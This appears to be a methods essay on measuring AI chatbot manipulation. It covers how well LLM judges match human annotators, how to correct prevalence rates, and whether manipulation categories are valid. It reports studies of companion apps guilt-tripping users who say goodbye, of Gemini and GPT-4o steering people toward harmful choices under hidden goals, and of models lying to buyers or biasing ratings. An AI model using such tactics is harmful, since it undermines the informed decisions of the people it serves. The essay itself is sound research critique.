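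For the dinner exchange, the prompt would contain the entry for guilt-tripping, the woman's message about leaving and the chatbot's reply. Gemini might quote "I'll wait here alone" and score the reply 7, which would just meet the cutoff Moore and colleagues used for most codes. They raised the cutoff to 9 for a few codes, including those about self-harm and violence, to reduce false alarms.

Gemini also ran on its default setting, which adds some randomness, so a message that scored 7 on one run might score 6 on the next. A team can measure this variation by labeling a sample twice.

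Researchers check a language model's labels by comparing them with people's labels. The table below shows this comparison for 280 messages that Moore and colleagues drew at random, 10 for each code. "Present" means at least two of three people thought the code applied.

| | People: present | People: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model: flagged | 19 | 30 |
| Model: not flagged | 6 | 225 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that people confirm, here 19 of 49, or 39%. Recall is the share of messages with the behavior that the model flags, here 19 of 25, or 76%. Specificity is the share of messages without the behavior that the model correctly does not flag, here 225 of 255, or 88%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 87%, but it was this high mainly because most messages were easy to recognize as not having the behavior.

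The model flagged 17.5% of these messages and people flagged 8.9%, so a rate based on the model's labels would, on average, be about twice as high as one based on people's.

### Moore and colleagues' 560 messages

Those 280 messages were half of the validation sample. For the other half, the researchers drew 10 messages that the model had flagged for each code. Seven of the researchers labeled the sample, with three reading each message, and none saw the model's answers.

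| Messages | Agreement among people | Model's agreement with the majority | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 random | 0.555 | 0.448 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 280 flagged by the model | 0.444 | 0.264 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| All 560 | 0.613 | 0.566 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The paper's main text reports the bottom row, the combined sample, where the model seems to do almost as well as a person. But agreement is higher there than in either half because mixing many obvious negatives with many likely positives makes the two easier to tell apart, which raises kappa. Recall in the bottom row is also too high, because a model can hardly miss messages chosen for having been flagged. The random half is a better guide to how the model performed on the logs as a whole.

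Comparing 0.566 with 0.613 favors the model in another way, because the first figure measures its agreement with the majority of three people, while the second measures agreement between individuals. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with.

Results for individual codes come from only 20 messages each, but some differences are large. The model agreed well with people about romantic interest (0.90) and claims of sentience (0.89). For messages that facilitate violence, people agreed with one another at 0.88 but the model agreed with them at only 0.30, so the codebook was clear enough for people and the model still applied it poorly. For platonic affinity, people agreed with one another at 0.11 and the model agreed with them at 0.03, so a better model would not help much until someone rewrites the definition. The paper reports the model's agreement on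 misrepresented abilities as 0.08 in its discussion of limitations but 0.25 in its table.

The 37.5% rate for claims of grand significance looks especially doubtful. People confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages that the model flagged for this code. If that share held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12%, though with so few messages it could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. People also agreed poorly with each other about this code (0.17), so even the corrected figure depends on who was labeling.

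#### Reading every flagged message

Two of the researchers checked every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones (85%) but only 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). The validation sample had not shown this difference, since people had confirmed 8 of 10 flagged messages for each code.

Reviewing every message the model flagged removes false alarms but can't find messages the model missed. The random part of the sample contained only 10 messages for each of these codes. If the model had missed another 69 suicidal messages, those 10 would almost certainly have included none of them.

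The review also covered only what users wrote, but the finding that chatbots encouraged violence after a third of the violent messages depends on labels for the chatbots' replies too. In the validation sample, people confirmed 3 of the 10 replies flagged as facilitating violence and 3 of the 10 flagged as facilitating self-harm. The model's labels are probably right more often when a user has just threatened someone, because replies that facilitate violence are more likely then. Still, the hand-checked counts of user messages make those percentages look more certain than they are.

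Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read, because it can mislabel individual messages. For example, it labeled a plea to put down a knife as discouraging violence against others, though the user seemed to be in danger of self-harm. It also found platonic affinity in a message from a user who no longer knew whether to believe the chatbot.

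### Google DeepMind's clear and difficult cases

Akbulut and colleagues tested their LLM judge on 499 replies about public policy, taken from 271 conversations, some synthetic and some from earlier studies with people. Crowdworkers provided 5,401 labels, and academic experts and the researchers themselves added more. The judge's prompt included a few worked examples.

One test set contained clear positive and negative examples of each of the eight manipulative cues. Two to five outside experts labeled each example. The judge's accuracy was 0.948, precision 0.928 and recall 0.938.

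A second, harder set contained up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It included borderline cases but no obvious negatives. An updated judge relabeled these replies, and two people labeled them using written definitions and examples. Measured against the people's labels, the judge's accuracy was 0.573 and its precision was 0.699.

Some of this drop would happen with any judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies contain a cue, and a judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. It labels 945 replies correctly, so its accuracy is 0.945. If researchers keep only the 135 replies it flagged, 90 of those labels are correct and its accuracy is 0.67. The same judge scores lower because the researchers excluded the 855 replies it correctly cleared.

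Agreement coefficients drop even more. In this example the judge gives all 135 replies the same label, so Cohen's kappa is 0 and Krippendorff's alpha is about −0.2. The same selection lowers the updated Google DeepMind judge's scores, but less severely, because that judge didn't flag everything its predecessor had.

On the hard set, the judge's accuracy (0.573) was lower than its precision (0.699), the share of flagged replies it got right. Accuracy covers both flagged and cleared replies, so the judge must have been right less often about the replies it cleared. If the figures pool all eight cues, people saw the cue in more than two-fifths of the cleared replies, which fits Akbulut and colleagues' description of the judge as conservative.

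#### Whether the judge is more stable than people

Akbulut and colleagues then asked domain experts to label a few replies from the hard set. The experts' agreement with the judge was low (alpha = 0.15), but higher than their agreement with lay annotators (alpha = −0.046). The researchers suggest that the judge therefore captured a "more stable, albeit conservative" idea of manipulation.

Two figures so close to zero are weak evidence for this conclusion. An alpha of 0.15 is far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The difference between the two figures could also be due to chance. With 50 replies, for example, an alpha near zero would have a margin of error of almost 0.3.

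Nor does agreement with experts measure stability. To measure that, researchers would have to run the judge several times on the same replies.

The most important missing figure is the experts' agreement with one another. If their alpha was 0.7, the judge did badly by comparison, but if it was 0.1, the experts shared no standard that a judge could have learned. Experts and laypeople may still differ in how they judge manipulation. The eight cues came out of workshops with academics, so the judge's instructions may reflect how academics think about manipulation. That would put the judge closer to one group's view, but it wouldn't show that the judge is more stable.

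The judge's labels look good enough for counting clear cases, but the evidence doesn't show whose labels to trust on borderline ones. Comparisons are safer than absolute rates. For example, moderate errors wouldn't erase the gap between the 30.3% rate with instructions to manipulate and the 8.8% rate with only a hidden goal, if the errors were about equally common in both conditions.

### Whether a model can take an annotator's place

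An accuracy score alone can't establish whether a model is good enough, because human annotators also disagree with the majority. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) instead ask whether the model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Researchers set one annotator aside and check, item by item, whether she or the model agrees more with the others. Suppose they set Ana aside, and she says the dinner reply isn't guilt-tripping, while Ben, Chloe and the model say it is. That item counts as a success for the model only. If Ana and the model had chosen the same label, it would count as a success for both.

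The researchers then compare the two shares of successes, after adding a margin to the model's share because the model is cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.1 when the model is compared with crowdworkers, 0.15 with trained annotators and 0.2 with experts. They repeat this for Ben and Chloe, adjust for running several tests, and accept the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The larger allowance for experts makes sense when the budget is limited, but it lets a model pass even if the model is noticeably worse than the experts it replaces. A team that chose experts because lay readers miss subtle manipulation should probably use a smaller allowance.

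Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, but it still matters for taxonomies that a model could pass on one category and fail on another. In a dataset about chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects. The models often failed on aspects that needed more emotional intelligence or knowledge of context.

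When a category is rare, a model can also pass the basic test without finding any manipulation. Suppose three annotators each flag 6 of 100 replies, 2 that all three flag and 4 that nobody else does. Compared with each annotator, a model that flags nothing would match the other two less well on the 2 shared replies, better on the 4 that she alone flagged, and equally well on the remaining 94, so it would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which a team studying manipulation would usually need.

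#### Results with newer models

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that works even when different people labeled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates agreement. By default, the model passes if the results show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For instance, if people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

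This version uses alpha, so it would reject the model that cleared every reply. In that example, alpha would fall from about 0.29 to 0.13, which is more than the allowed drop of 0.07.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The table shows how alpha changed on six text datasets when two of the newer models, prompted to reason step by step, replaced one in three human annotators.

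| Dataset | People only | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive messages to chatbots) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Scruples (moral judgments) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| DICES-350 (safety of chatbot conversations) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Of the 201 pairs of model and dataset, 71 passed with the default prompt. All the text models passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on Persuasion, the dataset closest to manipulation. No model passed on Loneliness either, even though people agreed almost perfectly on it, so low human agreement doesn't explain the failures.

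Passing the test means little when human annotators barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model choosing labels at random could pass once alpha among the human annotators fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. In *ChatbotManip*, negging (0.17) falls below that threshold, while guilt-tripping (0.23) and emotional blackmail (0.24) are just above it. On Google DeepMind's hard set, experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance, so passing such a test there would not show that a model labels manipulation reliably.

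The best evidence for the new test comes from photographs, because researchers know what the photographs show. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Researchers have no such correct answers for manipulation. A model that misses the same things people miss can still pass. A model can also pass by following the majority, so if most annotators mistake flattery for politeness, a model that does the same will look like a good substitute for them. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators whose view matters.

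### Results that depend on the model and the prompt

Two reasonable prompts can produce different labels, and so can two models given the same prompt. This matters most when researchers want to know whether a difference is real, for example whether a new companion app guilt-trips people less than the old one.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how easily someone could get a false result by choosing which model and prompt to use for labeling. It took comparisons in which no true difference existed and labeled the texts with many combinations of model and prompt. In 94.4% of these comparisons, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher who keeps trying combinations can therefore nearly always find one that gives the result she wants, although 94.4% is not the error rate of a typical combination.

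Some false positives are due to chance. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20, so 20 independent tests would give at least one about 64% of the time. Model annotators add systematic errors. For example, a model might mistake a new app's longer replies for pressure. The risk of false results was lower with larger models, which also labeled more accurately.

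The paper recommends that researchers register their models and prompts before seeing any results, then report results from all of them. Researchers studying manipulation should also register the score cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 7 to 9 usually increases precision and lowers recall, so a company could halve its published rate of manipulation without changing its chatbot.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied how programmers work with coding agents in *SWE-chat*. For each labeling task, they tried several models with several prompt wordings, compared the results with experts' labels, and used the best combination for the full dataset. This is better than picking a model by reputation. But chance usually inflates the top score a little, so a team should measure the chosen combination's accuracy on new items, as it would with a revised codebook.

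The same caution applies to Omar and colleagues' results. When they counted each model's best prompt, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95, but they knew which prompt was best only after running the test.

No style of prompt was reliably better. Asking models to reason before answering lowered their scores in 45% of Calderon and colleagues' comparisons. In the newer study, 35.3% of pairs passed with reasoning and 37.3% with a plain request for a label. A majority vote over several prompts did somewhat better, at 41.3%. Four worked examples helped nearly all the older models, but in the newer study examples did not help overall.

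### When a model judges its own work

Developers often want to use their best model to check their other models, or even its own outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Training a model to recognize its own writing strengthened this preference.

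Their experiments concerned the quality of summaries, so they don't show that a model will overlook guilt trips in its own replies. Researchers can easily test this by having people label replies from several models, then checking whether the judge misses more manipulation in replies from its own model family. Moore and colleagues had less reason to worry about this, because they used Gemini to label conversations that mostly came from GPT-4o.

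A language model's labeling errors are harder to detect when the same model does several jobs. Suppose a model writes examples of manipulative and harmless conversation, labels them, and later judges a new chatbot. If it treats flattery as ordinary good manners, it will put flattery in the harmless examples, label it harmless, and fail to flag it in the chatbot. Its labels will be consistent at every step, so agreement figures will not reveal the error. Contro and colleagues reduced this risk in *ChatbotManip* by having people label the conversations that models had written.

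Researchers can partly avoid this by giving the annotator better evidence than the model under test receives. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 29,480 clips from films and recorded games of Werewolf, in which some players must hide their role. It has six categories, including withholding, evasion and fabrication. Several AI agents used sources such as the screenplay or the players' secret roles to work out the facts, what the speaker knew, and what an honest answer would have contained. Another agent then chose the label, and a separate step checked it against the evidence. The models under test saw only the clip, which lasted at most 12 seconds.

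An annotator that has read the screenplay can identify a lie that isn't apparent from the clip alone, so its labels are based on more than a model's guess. But the screenplay doesn't define the boundary between withholding and evasion. If the annotating agents and the tested models make the same mistake about that boundary, the tested models' wrong answers will be scored as correct. People could check for this by labeling a random sample of clips using the same evidence.

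### Correcting a rate for known errors

If researchers know how often a model annotator makes mistakes, they can correct the rate of manipulative outputs estimated from its labels. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical screening.

The flagged share has two parts: manipulative replies that the model caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. If *π* is the true rate, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, the flagged share is *q* = *rπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*). Solving for the true rate gives:

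*π* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

Suppose the model flags 8% of replies as manipulative, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of manipulative replies is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 353 are manipulative, and the model flags 318 of them. It also flags 482 of the 9,647 harmless replies. More than half of its 800 flags are therefore wrong, even though it labels 95% of harmless replies correctly.

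#### When the formula fails

When manipulation is rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to specificity. If researchers estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 200 harmless replies, the true value could easily lie between 0.92 and 0.98. The corrected rate would be 0% at 0.92 and 6.8% at 0.98, so reporting only the 3.5% estimate leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Recall and specificity must also be measured on a representative sample. In Moore and colleagues' full set of 560 messages, half of which the model had already flagged, recall was 0.96 and specificity 0.69. The other half was a random sample, and the model flagged 17.5% of it. Correcting that rate with the full-set figures gives an impossible prevalence of about −22%, whereas people found the behaviors in 8.9% of the random sample.

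Error rates can also vary by kind of text. If the Google DeepMind figures for clear cases pool all eight cues, the judge's specificity for a single cue is about 0.95 on those cases. But in synthetic conversations where the model was just helping someone decide, the judge found at least one cue in only 1.9% of replies. A false-alarm rate of 5% per cue would have produced many more flags, so the judge must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary replies than on the test examples. Applying the formula here would again give a negative rate.

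This is especially dangerous when comparing two chatbots. If the judge flags 8% of replies from each but its specificity is 0.95 for one and 0.97 for the other, the true rates are 3.5% and 5.7%.

Finally, the formula treats the human labels as correct. When people often disagree about the labels, it can only estimate how often those particular people would have flagged a reply. If the model's labels are no better than guesses, *r* + *s* equals 1 and the formula divides by zero.

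#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more flexible method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. A model labels the whole collection, and people label a random sample of it. Researchers then add the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample to the model's overall rate.

Suppose the model flags 8% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 500 of those replies, it flags 40 and people flag 18. The model's rate is too high by 22 in 500, or 4.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 3.6%. Because the sample comes from the same collection, researchers don't have to assume that error rates measured elsewhere still apply.

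The method saves effort only if the model is accurate enough. Suppose the model flagged 16 of the 18 replies that people flagged in this sample, plus 24 others. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone also give 3.6%, but with a margin of 1.6 points, so adding the model's labels has made the estimate less precise. If people and the model had disagreed on only 5 of the 500 replies, the margin would have been about 1 point. Later versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when they are noisy.

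Rare categories need a different sample. A team could have people read 250 of the 800 flagged replies and 250 of the 9,200 cleared ones. If people confirm 100 of the flagged replies and find one manipulative reply among the cleared ones, the estimate is 320 + 37 = 357 manipulative replies, or 3.6%. Most of the uncertainty is in the estimate of 37, which rests on a single reply. Finding one in 250 is compatible with up to about 2% of the cleared replies being manipulative, or some 200 replies. Many teams read only the replies the model flags, so they can't estimate how many manipulative replies it missed.

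## Whether the categories measure manipulation

Correcting a model annotator's errors brings its reported rate of manipulation closer to the rate people would have reported, but those people may have been labeling something other than manipulation. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar error in American healthcare. Software chose patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs, on the assumption that people who cost more need more care. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and in one system only 18% of the chosen patients were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because cost was the wrong measure of need.

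A rate of guilt-tripping could be wrong in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence that a measure is valid, and four of them are especially useful for a taxonomy of manipulation:

- Content validity: the categories cover the whole field and nothing outside it.
- Convergent validity: a category's labels agree with other measures of the same behavior.
- Discriminant validity: the labels don't mainly track some other property, such as rudeness.
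- Predictive validity: the labels forecast things that manipulation should be connected with, such as effects on people.

On this view, validity is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine it whenever they use a measure in a new context, so a codebook tested on policy debates needs new tests before anyone uses it on companion apps. More labels won't settle disputes about the concept itself, such as whether flattery is manipulation.

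### Whether the list covers the field

To test content validity, a team could ask people who have never seen its taxonomy to read a random sample of replies, pick out anything manipulative, and describe it in a sentence. The team would then apply its categories to the flagged replies and count how many fit no category.

The farewell study shows how much a narrow list of categories can miss. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*) that if his team had cared about only one tactic, such as emotional neglect, it would have missed the other ways of keeping people engaged. The published shares imply that about 79 of the 374 manipulative replies contained emotional neglect. With only that category, the measured rate of manipulation for the same apps would have been 7.9% instead of 37.4%.

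Lists can also include behavior that isn't manipulative. "Emotional pressure to respond" covers questions such as "Why? Are you going somewhere?", which a friend might ask out of interest. Annotators could test the category by applying the same codebook to goodbyes between friends. If they found it just as often there as in model outputs, it would be a poor sign of manipulation.

Content validity also covers how categories combine into a total. Akbulut and colleagues count a reply as manipulative if it contains at least one of their eight cues, so a reply with one mild appeal to fear counts the same as a reply that appeals to fear and guilt and makes a false promise. Wallach and colleagues, in an example about demeaning text, add up every occurrence. The two rules could rank the same models differently, so a team should choose based on what it thinks makes one reply worse than another.

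### Whether categories agree and separate as they should

Suppose people receive 200 replies from a companion app and rate how guilty and how curious each one made them feel. Annotators separately score the same replies for guilt-tripping and curiosity hooks. A researcher would hope for correlations like these invented ones:

| | Users felt guilty | Users felt curious |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: guilt-tripping | 0.55 | 0.10 |
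| Annotators: curiosity hook | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The two high figures are convergent evidence, because different methods agree about the same thing. The two low figures are discriminant evidence. If all four were about 0.5, the annotators might only be noticing that a reply is emotional. The table is a small version of one Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses their table to check measures of how well explanations of AI models work. The full version also compares the annotators' two scores with each other. A correlation of 0.8 between them would suggest that both reflect one general impression.

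Agreement between two measures proves little if they have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a score predicting crime from arrest records will agree with other scores built on arrest records, even though some arrests are false and many crimes don't lead to an arrest. Two model annotators that use the same faulty codebook would agree for a similar reason.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops a stricter test for prediction software, in which a measure should predict outcomes of its own concept better than outcomes of a neighboring one. Applied to manipulation, this means labels for guilt-tripping should predict guilt better than they predict anger. The farewell experiment gives little reason to expect that they would, since anger helped explain people's responses and guilt did not.

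Experiments can also separate things that usually occur together. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,160 people chat with a companion chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Curiosity and enjoyment correlated at 0.74, so a researcher with only that figure might have treated them as one feeling. But when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, curiosity rose and enjoyment didn't. After the longer chats, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 with the hint and 52 with a neutral goodbye, while enjoyment averaged 57 and 58. The hint kept people talking equally well after short and long chats.

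### Gemini with and without instructions to manipulate

The largest test of predictive validity so far is Akbulut and colleagues' set of nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). The 10,101 participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

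- Explicit steering: Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden side to argue for and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a hidden side but no instructions to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- Control: participants used no AI and read cards with arguments slanted toward one side.

Conversations with Gemini lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a civic group, not knowing that the researchers had made it up. In finance, they could stake bonus money on an investment plan, and in health, they could give up some of it for a trial of a supplement.

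The table shows the policy results, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" means that someone moved at least halfway from her starting point to the end of the scale she already leaned toward.

| Policy studies | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their opinion | 56% | 55% | 47% |
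| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Gemini used cues more than three times as often under explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Talking to Gemini changed the outcomes compared with reading the cards, except for donations, where the difference could be due to chance.

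Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues doesn't consistently predict their success, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. If cues occurred independently in each of five replies, about 84% of conversations under explicit steering would contain at least one, compared with 37% under non-explicit steering. Even if seeing a cue made people 10 percentage points more likely to change sides, the two groups would differ by only about 5 points. The observed difference was between 3 and 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

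Explicit steering had a larger effect in some of the other studies. In finance, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their preference under explicit steering and 42% under non-explicit steering. In health, the corresponding figures were 59% and 50% for strengthening a preference, and 55% and 41% for changing sides. Only these three of the 12 comparisons across the domains differed significantly, and none concerns behavior. The researchers had tested their model annotator only on policy conversations, so they did not count cues in finance or health, the two domains where the instructions made a significant difference.

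The outcomes also include honest persuasion. A participant who changed sides because Gemini gave her a good argument counts the same as one who changed sides because it frightened her. A condition in which the model openly argues for the same side, without manipulative cues, would help separate honest persuasion from manipulation. The cards can't do this, because they differ from a conversation in many other ways. In health, where the cards were reviews from a focus group, they strengthened opinions more often (58%) than Gemini did under non-explicit steering (50%).

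Results from one country may not predict those from another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons of outcomes. They were less likely to strengthen their opinions on policy and health, for example, but more likely to act on them.

The studies also contain a little convergent evidence. Policy participants rated how balanced Gemini's perspective was on a five-point scale, and their ratings averaged 3.70 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups rated Gemini's helpfulness almost identically, at 4.25 and 4.24.

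### Why the cue correlations aren't causal

Akbulut and colleagues compared individual policy conversations and found that changes of mind correlated negatively with cues of fear and guilt and positively with maligning a group. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did. Gemini chose when to use guilt trips, possibly in response to the person, so the negative correlation doesn't show that they backfire.

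Suppose 100 participants are stubborn and 100 are open-minded. Whatever the model writes, 20% of the stubborn participants and 60% of the open-minded ones change their minds. The model appeals to guilt when someone resists, so it uses guilt on 60 of the stubborn participants and 20 of the open-minded ones.

| | Conversations | Changed their minds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt used | 80 | 24 | 30% |
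| Guilt not used | 120 | 56 | 47% |

Guilt seems to lower the rate by 17 points even though it has no effect. Topics could also produce a false correlation in the other direction. If people hold weak opinions about a policy that also has an obvious group to blame, maligning that group will appear to work.

To measure a cue's effect, researchers have to choose at random who receives it. They could let the model write its replies as usual, then add a guilt-inducing sentence to a random half of them and a neutral sentence of the same length to the rest.

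### Goodbyes that kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned messages. In their main experiment, people who had said goodbye could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and the app's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to quit such an app and to speak badly of it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would quit | Would speak badly of it |
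|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than a neutral reply, and readers rated all five as more manipulative. The ratings are convergent evidence that the researchers' general label matches other people's judgments. The Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics from the audit worked, but the experiment didn't test one of them, ignoring the user's goodbye.

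How well a category predicts harm depends on the harm. A team worried about apps that hold people's attention would rank fear of missing out first, while a team that relied on complaints would hardly notice it. People saw appeals to fear of missing out as manipulative but were no more inclined to leave the app, warn others or hold the company liable. Emotional neglect had the smallest effect on time spent in the app but nearly the largest on the wish to quit.

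However, the experiment used only one message for each tactic, so it compares five messages better than five categories. The fear-of-missing-out reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A person has to write back to hear the rest, which by itself adds messages. An offer to show the user a selfie belongs to the same category and might work less well. Testing ten or twenty real messages from each category would show whether the differences come from the tactics or the wording.

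Extra time is also an imperfect measure of successful manipulation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% wrote something polite, such as "You take care of yourself too." The replies had delayed them, but many stayed only long enough to say goodbye again.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

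Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave some chatbots a list of tactics and others only a goal. Their 233 participants asked GPT-4o for advice about purchases or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. One chatbot was neutral, with the goal of helping. The second was manipulative and earned points for steering people to a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal as the second and a list of established psychological tactics. The researchers gave all three the participant's personality traits.

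| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, but the pattern is the same. A hidden goal greatly increased harmful choices, and adding a list of tactics did not visibly increase them further.

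This fits the policy results for Gemini, and it weakens the case for evaluations that look for a few famous tactics. But the study doesn't show that tactics are irrelevant. The percentages imply about 114 purchase decisions in each manipulative group, so the difference between the groups has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The breakdown of tactics also covers only the chatbot that was given the list. The other chatbot may have used the same tactics without the list, since GPT-4o's training data included plenty of advertising.

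"Pleasure induction" made up 46% of the chatbot's replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases, while guilt trips made up 5% and 2%. Neither the seven tactics in *ChatbotManip* nor Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues include a category for charm or pleasure. This is a gap in content validity, because an annotator using either list could miss the tactic this chatbot used most often. Replies outside Sabour and colleagues' own list were rare (1% to 3%), but the chatbot had been given that list.

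Participants' opinions of the chatbots revealed little about what the chatbots were doing. In conversations about purchases, 87% found the chatbot with only a hidden goal helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. For emotional problems, the figures were 86% and 8%. A team that used such feedback for its convergent test would wrongly conclude that its annotators were seeing manipulation where none existed. The team would do better to tell participants about the hidden goal afterwards, show them the conversation again and ask which replies had steered them.

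### One trait or several

If manipulativeness were a stable trait of a model, the most manipulative model in one setting would tend to be among the most manipulative in others. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 13,590 scenarios across six environments.

| Environment | The model's task | What the researchers measured |
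|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | State how much it values some tokens, which determines its share | Overstating the value by more than 10% |
| Debate | Argue the false side of a question | Whether jurors moved toward that side |
| Village commons | Divide tokens between itself and a shared pool | The share it kept |
| Sales | Answer a buyer's questions about a product | Misleading or false answers |
| Committee | Rate candidates while secretly tied to one | Bias in its first, private ratings |
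| Inbox triage | Sort emails under a hidden instruction to bury a topic | How much more often it misrouted that topic |

For each of the first five environments, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. They calculated the rank correlation for each of the ten pairs of environments. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.055, and four of the ten were negative. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in sales.

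For example, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had permission to manipulate, it kept 99.7% of its tokens in the village, but only 19% of its answers to buyers were misleading or false.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but six models are too few to establish this. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before the usual test can distinguish it from zero, and none of the ten correlations came close. The average correlation among five unrelated rankings typically falls within 0.14 of zero, so the observed 0.055 is what we would expect without a common trait, but a modest common trait could also produce it by chance. With 30 models, the test could detect a correlation of about 0.36 between two environments.

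Measurement noise also pulls correlations toward zero. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂). If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, since it would have to be extreme to reduce the correlations produced by a strong trait to almost zero.

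The bigger problem is that the measures cover different things. Zaman and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone by distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. False answers to a buyer fit this definition well. Keeping tokens is selfish, but it doesn't influence anyone's decision through information. The committee score comes from ratings made before any discussion, when the model hasn't yet tried to sway the other members. The debate score depends partly on how easily the jurors are persuaded. Rankings by selfishness, bias, lying and skill in debate would probably differ even among people.

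The low correlation is therefore stronger evidence that these six scores don't measure one thing than that no trait exists. Evaluators still have a practical reason to be cautious, because they could not have predicted which models would mislead customers from the models' behavior in the debates alone.

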